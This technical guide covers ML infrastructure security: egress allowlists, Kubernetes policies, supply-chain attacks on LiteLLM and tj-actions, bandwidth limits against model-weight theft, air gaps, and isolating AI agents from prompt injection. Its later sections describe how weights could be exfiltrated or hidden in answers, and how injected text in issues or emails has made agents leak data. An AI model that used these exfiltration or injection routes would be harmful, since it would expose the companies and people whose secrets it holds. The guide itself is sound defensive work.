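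Zones that share one Kubernetes cluster are not fully isolated from each other, because malware such as the March LiteLLM stealer, which StepSecurity analysed, can spread to every machine in the cluster. If a company had separate clusters for building and serving, the stealer would have compromised only one of them.

Rules for incoming connections also matter. If LiteLLM's agent platform had accepted connections only from the company's own network, an attacker would have needed more than the leaked master key that Wang describes.

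### Supplying packages and models from an internal mirror

An internal mirror is a server on the company's network that holds copies of outside packages, container images and models. It lets most jobs run with no internet access at all. The download zone fills it as follows:

1. A job reads the reviewed lock file and fetches exactly the files it lists. It fetches each model by commit.
2. The job scans the files and copies them to the mirror.
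3. Machines in the other zones install from the mirror and load models from internal storage.

For Python packages and a Hugging Face model, the first step could use these commands (with the invented model name from earlier and a shortened hash):

```
python -m pip download --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt -d wheels/
hf download AIOrg/Translator_v1 --revision 3f1c… \
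    --local-dir models/translator
```

The `--only-binary` option matters even on the download machine, because pip may run a source archive's build code just to download it. This machine has open internet access, so it should run as little outside code as possible and hold no credentials except those for adding files to the mirror.

On the training machines, one setting in pip's configuration file replaces PyPI with the mirror:

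```
[global]
index-url = https://packages.corp.example/simple/
```

Similarly, setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` makes Hugging Face's libraries report an error immediately when a script requests a model that isn't on disk, instead of trying to contact the hub.

Many teams prefer a mirror that fetches a package the first time someone asks for it, because nobody has to prepare the files in advance. The machines that install from it still don't need internet access, but it will pass on a poisoned release as readily as PyPI would, so it needs a cooldown. Either kind of mirror can also keep supplying malware after PyPI has removed it. PyPI removed LiteLLM 1.107.0 within two hours, but a mirror that had already copied it would have kept serving it until someone deleted it. The mirror should record which machine fetched which file so the team can find the machines it needs to rebuild.

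### Writing the allowlist from recorded traffic

Few teams can list from memory every address their jobs connect to. A firewall or proxy can record these addresses over a few weeks, along with the machine, the job and the amount of data sent. The recording also needs to cover rare events, such as a monthly retraining run or the recovery of a crashed job.

Traffic logs should be kept away from the machines they describe, for example on the firewall, where restarting a container doesn't affect them. Cornelißen reports LiteLLM's warning that container restarts and emptied temporary folders can erase traces of the October malware, so a user who finds none on a machine can't be sure it was clean.

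Someone then turns the record into an allowlist by asking which job needs each destination and why. This takes longer than approving the whole record, but without it the allowlist would include any destination that malware was already sending data to. Each entry should give the exact host name and port, the job, an owner and a review date.

Lookalike domains make this review harder. The March malware sent its data to models.litellm.cloud. On a machine that runs LiteLLM, a hurried reviewer could easily mistake that for a genuine service. According to OpenSourceMalware, the attacker registered litellm.cloud at about 16:32 UTC on 23 March to imitate the project's real domain, litellm.ai. That was some 18 hours before the first malicious upload. The October attacker's domain was eight days old when the malware came out. Looking up the registration date of each unfamiliar domain would have raised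 suspicion in both cases, and some DNS filters automatically block domains less than a month old. Attackers can get around an age limit by registering their domains earlier, so it can supplement the list but not replace it.

The team should first run the allowlist in alert-only mode, in which the firewall reports connections that aren't on the list but lets them through. This reveals jobs that the recording missed and may also reveal an attack, as it did in March 2025.

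### How an unexpected connection exposed the tj-actions attack

The GitHub action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files a code change modifies. More than 23,000 repositories used it, according to Unit 42. On 14 March 2025, an attacker used an access token stolen from the project's bot account to point the action's version tags at a malicious commit. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 affected tags. The commit was titled "lock file maintenance" and named the update tool Renovate as its author, but it had no verified signature.

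Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, explains what happened when a build job on Linux ran the altered action:

1. The action downloaded a Python script from gist.githubusercontent.com, where GitHub hosts short files that anyone can post.
2. The script ran with administrator rights and read the memory of the program that was running the job.
3. A further command picked out the values marked as secrets, encoded them twice and printed them in the build log.

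Anyone can read the build logs of a public repository. GitHub normally hides secrets in them, and the encoding was probably meant to get around this. Sharma found no evidence that the malware sent the secrets anywhere else.

Harden-Runner, a tool that monitors the connections of build jobs, raised the alarm because the jobs it was watching had not connected to gist.githubusercontent.com before, according to StepSecurity, the company that sells the tool. An advisory in the OSV vulnerability database gives the same explanation but seems to rely on StepSecurity, while Unit 42 credits "security researchers" in general. The attack itself is well documented, though Esler dates it to 16:57 UTC and Sharma to about 16:00. The earlier time fits better with Sharma's statement that StepSecurity had confirmed the compromise by 17:00.

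The alert did not protect the job that triggered it. Harden-Runner's `audit` setting, which Sharma used to reproduce the attack, records connections without stopping them. GitHub removed the action at about 14:00 the next day, some 22 hours after Sharma's starting time. Jobs that used the action in the meantime could still leak their secrets.

Blocking would probably have worked in this case, because without the downloaded script, the remaining commands would have had nothing to search and would have printed an empty line. But the allowlist would have needed exact host names. Teams often allow everything under githubusercontent.com because GitHub delivers other files from there, and that rule would have let the script through.

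The attacker could also have put the script in the malicious commit instead of downloading it. The job would then have made no unusual connection, and an egress filter couldn't have stopped the leak, because it went through the log that the job always has to send to GitHub. Pinning the action to an earlier commit would have prevented both versions of the attack, and removing administrator rights from the job would have made it much harder for the script to read another program's memory.

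### What each enforcement point can see

A team can enforce an allowlist in several places, and they differ mainly in how much of each connection they can examine.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port rules | The numerical address and port | Anything else hosted at an allowed address |
| Kubernetes network policy | Addresses, ports and the labels on containers | The same, and often containers that use the host machine's network directly |
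| DNS filter | The name that a program looks up | Connections to a numerical address, which need no lookup |
| Proxy that checks host names | The name of the site and the amount of data | An attacker's account on an allowed site |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | The full web address, the type of request and its contents | Data that the malware has already encrypted, sent to a permitted place |

Address rules are simple and work well for internal services, whose addresses rarely change. They work poorly for public websites. PyPI, for example, uses a content delivery network, which serves many customers' websites from shared addresses, so a rule that allowed those addresses would also allow many other sites.

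A DNS filter blocks lookups of domain names that aren't on the allowlist. It is easy to set up and covers every program that uses domain names, but it doesn't inspect the connection that follows, so it also needs a firewall to block connections made directly to IP addresses.

A proxy makes connections on behalf of other machines. When a program opens an encrypted web connection, it usually sends the site's name unencrypted first, and the proxy can compare that name with the list of allowed sites. Malware could claim to be contacting pypi.org while connecting to the attacker's address. To prevent this, the proxy should look up the name itself and connect to the address it finds. The firewall must also block every outbound route except the one through the proxy, because malware can ignore a machine's proxy settings.

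A decrypting proxy can distinguish downloads from uploads and one GitHub repository from another. It works only if every machine trusts a certificate authority that the company runs. Python programs often use their own list of trusted authorities, so installs may fail until someone adds the company's authority to that list. Passwords and keys sent through the proxy are readable there, which makes it a very attractive target for attackers.

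A good starting point for most teams is address rules for internal traffic and a proxy that checks host names for everything else. Decrypting traffic is worth the effort mainly in the build zone, where jobs hold publishing keys and need access to large public services such as GitHub.

Jobs on GitHub's own machines run outside the company's network, so the company's network filter doesn't cover them. A tool such as Harden-Runner can enforce the list of allowed destinations on the machine itself, but malware with administrator rights might turn it off. Running sensitive jobs on the company's own machines lets the company filter their traffic at the network, where the malware can't turn the filter off.

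### A default-deny policy for the training zone

A default-deny policy blocks every connection except those it lists. The policy below applies to a Kubernetes namespace (a named division of a cluster) called "training". It lets jobs look up DNS names and contact the internal mirror at the example address 10.20.0.15.

```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-egress
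  namespace: training
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
    - Egress
  egress:
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels:
              kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
          podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              k8s-app: kube-dns
      ports:
        - protocol: UDP
          port: 53
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 53
    - to:
        - ipBlock:
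            cidr: 10.20.0.15/32
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 443
```

| Lines | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `apiVersion`, `kind` | This file is a Kubernetes network policy. |
| `metadata`, `name`, `namespace` | The policy's name, and the namespace it applies to. |
| `spec` | The rules start here. |
| `podSelector: {}` | The empty braces select every pod in the namespace. A pod is one container, or a few that run together. |
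| `policyTypes`, `Egress` | The policy covers outgoing connections and blocks any that the rest of the file doesn't list. |
| `egress` | The list of exceptions starts here. |
| First `to`, with both selectors and their `matchLabels` | Pods may contact the cluster's DNS service, which carries the label `kube-dns` in the namespace `kube-system`. |
| `ports`, UDP and TCP 53 | They may do so only on the standard DNS port, with either of the two protocols that DNS uses. |
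| Second `to`, `ipBlock`, `cidr` | Pods may contact the mirror. The ending `/32` limits the rule to that one address. |
| `ports`, TCP 443 | They may do so only on the port for encrypted web traffic. |

A real training zone would need further entries for storage and the experiment tracker. If a training run spreads over several machines, its pods must also be able to reach each other, which takes one more exception:

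```
    - to:
        - podSelector: {}
```

In the DNS rule, the two selectors belong to one list item, so a pod has to match both. Adding a single dash in front of `podSelector` would make them alternatives, and the training jobs could then contact every pod in `kube-system`, where Kubernetes keeps its own services.

Network policies also add up. If another policy in the same namespace allows the whole internet, this one can't take that permission away. More surprisingly, Kubernetes accepts network policies even when the cluster's networking software doesn't enforce them, and it gives no warning. The team therefore has to test the policy from inside a training pod:

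```
curl --max-time 5 https://example.com
curl --max-time 5 https://1.1.1.1
curl --max-time 5 https://packages.corp.example
```

The first two commands should fail and the third should succeed. The second contacts an outside server by its IP address, so it would succeed if the team had only a DNS filter.

### When an allowlist would have stopped the LiteLLM malware

The policy above would have blocked both addresses that the March malware used. The malware sent stolen data to models.litellm.cloud, and its backdoor used checkmarx.zone, a domain that imitated the security company Checkmarx. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing research by the company Forcepoint, reports that the backdoor waited 300 seconds before first trying to connect. A test that monitored a new package for only a minute or two would have missed that connection.

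The policy would also have blocked www.litellm.dev, which the stealer used in October. The backdoor that Singh analysed first read a server address from GitHub, which many allowlists would have permitted. Those allowlists would still have blocked the connection to that server unless the server also belonged to an allowed service.

The protection depends on how the team has set up the list. Both attacks would have succeeded against a firewall that allowed any address on port 443, a common setting because nearly all web traffic uses that port. They would also have succeeded if the list allowed any domain matching a pattern such as `*litellm*`, or if it was still in alert-only mode, since a single request was enough to send out the keys. Rules for a training cluster also don't protect a developer's laptop, and someone first noticed the March malware on a developer's machine.

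After the October attack, LiteLLM advised assuming that the malware had sent out every secret if the machine had internet access. A team with a default-deny policy could check its firewall log instead. If the log showed only blocked attempts, replacing the secrets would be less urgent but still sensible, because the malware had read them and might have found a route that the log didn't cover.

A LiteLLM gateway in the serving zone is the hardest machine to protect this way because it has to contact every company whose models it uses. Its allowlist would have blocked the malware's addresses, but another attacker could open an account with one of the allowed companies and upload the stolen data there.

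### How data can leave through allowed connections

The DNS rule in the policy leaves a gap of the kind that the fake torchtriton package used in 2022. A training pod can ask the cluster's DNS service for any name, and by default the service passes unfamiliar names on to the outside world. Malware can hide data in those names. A full name has at most 253 characters, of which about 237 are left after a short attacker's domain and the dots. If each character carries 5 bits, one lookup carries

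237 × 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 148 bytes

An SSH key of 3,000 bytes therefore needs 21 lookups, which would be easy to overlook in a busy log. The 263 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 70B would need about 1.8 billion lookups. This route is a serious risk for credentials but is very slow for model weights. Limits on outgoing bandwidth protect the weights more directly.

The training zone should have a DNS service that answers only for internal names. Jobs that go through a proxy don't need to look up outside names themselves, because the proxy does it for them. If a zone must look up outside names, the filter should allow only listed domains and raise an alert when a machine looks up many long names.

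Traffic to allowed services is harder to filter, because a rule that allows GitHub allows every account on it. The Trivy malware exploited this as a fallback, posting stolen secrets to a public repository in the victim's own account. An AI agent that follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page could leak data the same way.

A decrypting proxy can allow downloads from named repositories and block requests that create a repository or upload to one. The rule has to match on the URL as well as the HTTP method, because `git clone` uses the same method as an upload for some of its requests. Searching the traffic for stolen keys would not have found them, because the malware encrypted them first.

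Some services, including Microsoft's and Google's, let a company's proxy restrict traffic to the company's own accounts. This stops a thief from uploading data to a personal account. It might not stop malware like Trivy's, which used the victim's account. A better protection against such malware is a token that can't create repositories, together with a rule that forbids public ones. The simplest solution, where possible, is to put the code a job needs on the mirror and remove GitHub from that job's allowlist.

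A rule that allows traffic to every address under amazonaws.com also allows traffic to storage that an attacker has rented from Amazon, so the allowlist should name the company's own storage buckets.

### Traffic that stays inside the cloud provider

Traffic that stays within the cloud provider's systems may never pass through an egress filter at the edge of the company's network. The most important example is traffic to the metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, from which the LiteLLM malware requested temporary credentials in March and October. On Amazon's cloud, the ordinary address and port rules don't apply to this address or to the built-in DNS service.

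If no job on a machine needs the metadata service, the team can turn it off. Otherwise, the team can block containers from reaching it. The default-deny policy above normally does this, but that is worth testing too. Amazon's newer version of the service requires a program to fetch a token before asking for credentials. This stops attackers who can only trick a web server into making a simple request, but malware on the machine can fetch the token itself.

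The team should also limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. The machine's role (the set of permissions that comes with its temporary credentials) should cover only what its jobs need, such as reading one dataset and writing to one folder. The team can also add a condition that makes the provider refuse those credentials when they are used from outside the company's network. In October, this condition would have blocked attempts to use stolen credentials on Amazon's AI models from the attacker's own machine. For teams without such a condition, Cornelißen passes on LiteLLM's advice to search Amazon's activity log for any use of the role from outside, and for calls to `GetCallerIdentity` around the time of the installation. This request returns the identity behind a set of credentials.

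Data can also leave through private connections to storage. Cloud providers offer these so that large datasets don't have to cross the public internet, but the data then bypasses the internet firewall too. By default, such a connection may lead to any customer's storage, so an attacker who rents storage from the same provider could receive a copy of the training data without the transfer appearing in the firewall's log. The team can prevent this by attaching a policy that limits the connection to the company's own storage.

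### Broken jobs, old exceptions and open research

A default-deny policy will break some jobs, and in machine learning a failure can waste many hours of computation. A training run might work for 30 hours and then fail because the policy blocks the address where it saves its results. A short test run under the real policy, on a small dataset, can catch this if it includes saving, restarting from a saved copy and reporting the final scores.

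Filtering outbound traffic can cause failures that are hard to diagnose. PyPI's web pages are at pypi.org, but its files are at files.pythonhosted.org, so a download machine needs access to both. Hugging Face also delivers large files from separate addresses. Some libraries send usage statistics to their developers and may wait a long time for a reply. The firewall should refuse forbidden connections rather than silently ignore them, because a program that receives a refusal stops at once and usually names the address in its error message.

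When the filter breaks a job, people press for an exception, but they rarely ask for one to be removed. After a year or two, the allowlist may include services that no job uses any more, and perhaps a broad pattern that someone added in a hurry to meet a deadline. Expiry dates help, as does a monthly search for entries with no traffic in the past 90 days. The team should also track how long people wait for a new entry. If approval takes a week, staff will look for ways around the filter, such as running the job on a personal cloud account where the company has no controls.

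Researchers have the strongest case for open internet access because they try new packages and models every day, and their needs change too quickly for an allowlist. They can install anything in the research zone because its machines hold only public or synthetic data and keys with low spending limits. When an experiment succeeds, its code and lock file go through review, the download zone fetches the packages, and the job runs again in the training zone on the real data.

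This takes extra time and doesn't suit every project. Someone studying why the model gives bad answers to real customers needs the private conversations from the start, so they must work in the training zone, use packages from the mirror, and read documentation in a web browser on a separate computer. A quick way to add packages to the mirror makes this tolerable, but the cooldown still applies, so a researcher who wants to try yesterday's release on private data will have to wait.

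## Limiting bandwidth to protect model weights

A serving machine has to send answers to customers, so even a strict destination allowlist must let some data out. An attacker who controls the machine could send the model weights the same way. A daily limit on outgoing data makes this slow, because the weights are much larger than the text answers. One terabyte of weights takes up as much space as about 330 million pages of plain text.

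Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) was an early detailed proposal for limiting uploads to protect model weights. A thief who reaches most other secrets, such as emails or source code, can upload them within seconds, but weights are too large for that. A device that only counts outgoing bytes is also much easier to build and check than one that has to recognise stolen data.

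### Calculating the theft time

The time a theft takes is

T = W ÷ B

where W is the size of the weights and B is the bandwidth that the attacker can use without anyone stopping the theft.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI's models write 1 TB of text a day, scaling up from the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It also assumes that a leading model is about 1 TB in size. If a company with these figures set a limit of 1.2 TB a day, to leave some room for busy periods, the limit would average 111 megabits a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

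- If the attacker takes the whole limit: 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83 days, or 20 hours
- If the attacker takes only the spare capacity: 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days

The extra days give the security team more chances to notice the theft. If the team has a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, a five-day theft succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a fifty-day theft about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

Rinberg's figures for daily output and weight size may both be too low. A commenter on his post put output at 1 to 10 TB a day for each data centre and weights at 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". If a company's spare capacity is always 20% of its output, the time needed to steal the weights depends on the ratio of their size to output, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If output grows faster than the weights do, theft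 takes less time.

The calculation also has to include every copy of the model. If ten data centres each have 0.2 TB a day to spare, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different part of the weights from each and finish in half a day. Keeping the weights in fewer places reduces this risk. Redwood Research also suggests regularly reordering the model's internal parts without changing its answers, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together.

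### Compressing the model's answers

The company can't set the limit below what its customers need, but it can make their answers smaller. Redwood Research's scheme uses two groups of machines, with the limit between them:

1. An outer machine receives a customer's question, numbers it and passes it inward.
2. An inner machine, which holds the protected weights, writes the answer.
3. The inner machine compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model and sends out the result with the question's number.
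4. The outer machine restores the text with its own copy of the weaker model and sends it to the customer.

The weaker model can be publicly available, so its theft wouldn't matter. It helps compress text because predictable text needs fewer bits. If the model gives the next word a probability P, arithmetic coding can store that word in about −log₂ P bits, so a word with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Weights are much harder to predict than text, so this compression helps a thief far less.

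In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured several ways of compressing model output and compared them with earlier results. The table applies the compression ratios to the example, with the limit always set 20% above the compressed output.

| Compression | Size left | Theft using the whole limit | Theft using spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 hours | 5 days |
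| gzip, a common compression program | 33% | 2.5 days | 15 days |
| Prediction by a weaker model | 10% | 8.3 days | 50 days |
| Short rewrite, then prediction | 3% | 28 days | 167 days |

In the third row, the limit has fallen to 0.12 TB a day, of which only 0.02 TB is spare.

The ratios come from different kinds of text, so they aren't strictly comparable. The 10% figure is typical for Wikipedia. On real conversations with chatbots, an ordinary small model left 18%, and reaching 9% required training add-ons for particular subjects. The 3% figure comes from answers to maths and coding problems, where it is easy to check that a shorter version still contains the right solution. Customers who want the exact wording of a contract or a story couldn't accept a rewrite.

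Rinberg and colleagues also tried sending only ten bits. A small model outside the limit drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside answers each with one bit. This closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. But on some tests, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for real use.

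Compression also makes the system harder to run. The outer machines have to run the weaker model for every answer, and customers expect to see text as the model writes it. Redwood Research proposes sending ten tokens (pieces of words) at a time for 128 customers together. With very good compression, that batch might hold only 128 bits of text, while the address information on an ordinary internet packet takes at least 320 bits. The company would probably need its own network protocol to keep most of the bandwidth saving.

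Redwood Research hoped that a company might eventually send out less data over a model's whole life than its weights contain, which would make it impossible to steal them over the network. It estimated about a 25% chance of achieving this cheaply, and about a 60% chance that limits would at least be a useful line of defence. Sending out so little data now looks optimistic. A model that writes 1 TB a day produces about 180 TB in six months, so if its weights take up 1 TB, its output would need 180-fold compression, and no reliable method comes close. Limits can still delay a theft long enough for someone to stop it.

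### When the thief makes the weights smaller

A thief can also shorten the theft by compressing the weights before sending them. Many companies already serve quantised models, and storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model a quarter of the size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates, largely from tests on small models, that weights may be compressible 16 to 100 times, which could cut a theft from months to days.

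| Data the thief must send | Uncompressed answers, spare capacity | Answers compressed tenfold, whole limit | Answers compressed tenfold, spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 TB | 50 days | 83 days | 500 days |
| 1 TB | 5 days | 8.3 days | 50 days |
| 0.25 TB (a quarter) | 30 hours | 2.1 days | 12.5 days |
| 0.0625 TB (a sixteenth) | 7.5 hours | 12.5 hours | 3.1 days |
| 0.01 TB (a hundredth) | 1.2 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |

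A company that bases its limit on the full size of the weights could therefore overestimate its safety by a factor of 16 or more. It should instead base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing, and set it low enough to give its security team time to respond. In the bottom row, even tenfold compression of the answers leaves the team at most half a day.

### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

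Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put egress bandwidth controls on the secure environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company called these controls "preliminary" and, in the accompanying report, "experimental", whereas it described most of its other measures as established practice. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

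The controls helped even before the limits became that tight. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this work improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Any team that tries to set a limit would probably benefit similarly, since backups, logs and copies of training runs can easily use more bandwidth than the answers sent to customers.

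A bandwidth limit also needs an authorized exception, because the company sometimes has to move the weights itself. Anthropic requires two-party control for access to weights. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

Bandwidth controls were first on Anthropic's list of ten notable protections for weights in February 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, they were still among the ten in August. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six. It also gave no figures for its bandwidth limits in the May 2025 or February 2026 reports, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing its models' weights would take. Keeping the details of a security measure secret makes sense,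 but it prevents the public from checking how strong this one is.

Anthropic has since worked on a related weakness. A compromised machine could hide pieces of the weights in answers to accounts the attacker controls. This doesn't have to add traffic, so counting bytes would not reveal it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes combining a bandwidth limit with checks that answers came from the model, which leaves less room for hidden data. It also recommends releasing a message only if it matches an incoming request, and verifying customers' identities.

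In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype of such a check, which runs on real customer traffic and tests whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. By the time of the report, it had used the signatures to find one extremely rare and harmless fault. The system can therefore detect small discrepancies, though a deliberate attempt to hide data would be a harder test.

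### Enclaves and air gaps

In 2025, Anthropic described bandwidth limits as a step towards air gaps, which it thought might eventually be necessary. An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. The most detailed public plan for one is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

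The draft puts development, training and internal use of the model on an air-gapped network. "Weight enclaves" within that network hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. The enclaves run only tested and signed code. Hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave, so even an attacker who controlled all the software inside couldn't raise the limit. To stay below the cap, the enclave can remove the model's written reasoning and send out only the final answer.

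Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network cable may directly connect two enclaves. Staff who need to move more data than the cap allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which large developers may want to do. Their main stated assumption is that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. If this assumption doesn't hold, the company needs some other control.

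A network with no outside connections can't serve the public, so the plan mainly suits a company that uses its best models for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that to become more common as AI automates AI research. They want companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and say planning has to start now because secure buildings and chips take years to develop.

Anthropic has wavered on whether isolated networks are practical. In May 2026 it doubted they were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mainly to measure how much the security slowed people down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not tested physical security to match, which leaves a large gap if the attacker is a state that can send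 people as well as malware.

### Busy periods and blocked customers

A bandwidth limit has to allow for traffic peaks, and an attacker can use the spare capacity at quiet times. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, a fixed cap at that rate would leave two-thirds of the daily capacity unused.

A token bucket reduces this problem. The bucket gains permission to send data at a steady rate r and can store a limited amount b. Each outgoing byte uses up some of the stored permission. Over any period t, the total can't exceed

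r × t + b

With r at 1.2 TB a day and b at 0.1 TB, customer traffic could spike for an hour, but no more than 1.3 TB could leave in any 24 hours. A larger b reduces customers' waits at peak times but also lets a thief send out more data before being slowed to r.

Readers of Rinberg's post raised a different objection, that the worst case is unrealistic. A thief who used the entire limit would block answers to every customer for most of a day, and somebody would surely notice. This criticism is fair, and it means the defender is in a better position than the 20-hour figure suggests. A more cautious thief might use a tenth of the limit, or 0.12 TB a day, and would then need more than eight days. The worst case is still worth calculating because it doesn't assume that anyone notices the theft. The company can use it to work out how quickly it must be able to cut the connection once it knows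 about an attack.

Like an egress filter, the limit has to run on a device that the attacker doesn't control. Redwood Research suggests putting several independent counters from different manufacturers on the outgoing cable, and using a cable too slow to carry the weights quickly even if every counter fails.

### Staff who can reach the machines

A bandwidth limit can't stop someone who removes a drive or reads a chip's memory on site. Redwood Research therefore excludes physical theft from its 25% estimate. It proposes a building with one entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other.

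Anthropic can't arrange all of this itself, because its models also run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics argue that this conflicts with its security policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Such a team at a cloud company, backed by a senior executive, might get unlimited access to machines that hold the weights.

Part of the dispute concerns who counts as an insider. The policy change log in Anthropic (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It defined them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Critics take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, and on that reading the promise would still have covered espionage by cloud companies. If the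 word includes cloud staff, the exclusion is much wider than most readers would have guessed. People at Anthropic have defended the wider reading, but also said they believe the weights are well protected from cloud workers who can reach the machines but aren't authorised to use the weights.

It is unclear whether physical access to the hardware is enough to steal model weights. Defenders of the cloud companies point out that Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no employee can read a customer's data, and that the security company NCC Group found no gaps in that design. Anthropic also requires its hosting partners to match its own controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. These measures probably work well against a single dishonest technician.

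They are less convincing against a whole company or a state that has time alone with the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for, and that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor. A cloud company that stole weights would risk prosecution and its customers' trust, so such a theft seems unlikely today, but current hardware can't rule it out. Anthropic added physical security goals to its roadmap in October 2026, as it began to build more of its own data centres, where it can at least choose who enters.

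### Secrets that fit under any limit

Bandwidth limits protect weights only because weights are large. At a spare capacity of 0.2 TB a day, a 100-megabyte file can be sent out in about 43 seconds. Compressing answers tenfold raises that to about seven minutes. A company's training code, its notes on which methods work and its passwords could all be smaller than 100 megabytes, and a competitor might learn more from the training methods than from one finished model. Thiergart and colleagues count such research among the assets to protect, and rely on the air gap around the whole network to prevent its theft.

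The same problem affects small models. Many companies customise a public model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour. Rinberg considers a team that sends out 1 gigabyte a day and has a private 100-megabyte adapter. A thief using the whole daily allowance could take the adapter in 2.4 hours, or in about a day if the team compressed its traffic tenfold.

If the company adapting a language model to answer its customers' questions trains an adapter, a daily limit on outbound data would give the adapter little protection. Restricting where each machine can connect and who can read the adapter would protect it more. A limit is still easy to add to the training zone, since almost nothing needs to leave it, and could help protect the private conversations there, which may be much larger than the adapter.

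## Isolating AI agents that run code and read untrusted text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action. The company adapting a language model could use one to repair its data-cleaning scripts or find out why a training run crashed. Most of the thefts described so far needed malicious code on the victim's machine, but an agent can leak data without it. The agent already has tools for reading files and sending requests, and it may follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

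### How text turns into commands

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains a command and a request for its output. The agent runs the command, which sends the developer's last commit message to an attacker's server.

This works because the model receives the developer's request and the bug report as one sequence of tokens. Models can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source, as Willison warned in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025).

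Prompt injection can also start an attack on a package. AgentWiki's *Lethal Trifecta* describes how an attacker put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue for Cline, an AI coding tool. A bot that used a model to sort new issues read the title. The attacker then gained access to Cline's npm publishing credentials, and a malicious release followed.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

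*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to the data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can send data out. An agent that lacks any one of these three can't leak private data this way.

Removing one is more dependable than training the model to refuse injected instructions, or filtering them out, because an attacker can keep rewording the text. Suppose an agent ignores 99% of injected instructions. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

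1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent with no outbound connection can't send the data however persuasive the text is. Which element to remove depends on the job:

| Agent's job | What to remove | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing code that handles private data | The outbound channel | Read the data and any text |
| Surveying new papers and packages | Private data | Browse the web freely |
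| Preparing a release | Untrusted text | Use the release tools on reviewed code |

Untrusted text is usually the hardest of the three elements to remove, since even a dependency's README is written by a stranger. The company's support conversations are both private data and untrusted text, because any customer could have typed an instruction into one. An agent that reads them has two of the three elements, so the company has to cut off the agent's outbound connections.

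A team can split a job between two agents, one that reads the web and one that works offline on private data. The first agent's notes may pass an injected instruction to the second, which still cannot send anything out. But the second agent could write harmful code that might later run on a machine with internet access, so someone has to review its work before anyone uses it elsewhere.

### Leaks from Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Cowork

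EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how an attacker could steal data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for catching injected instructions and its removal of links.

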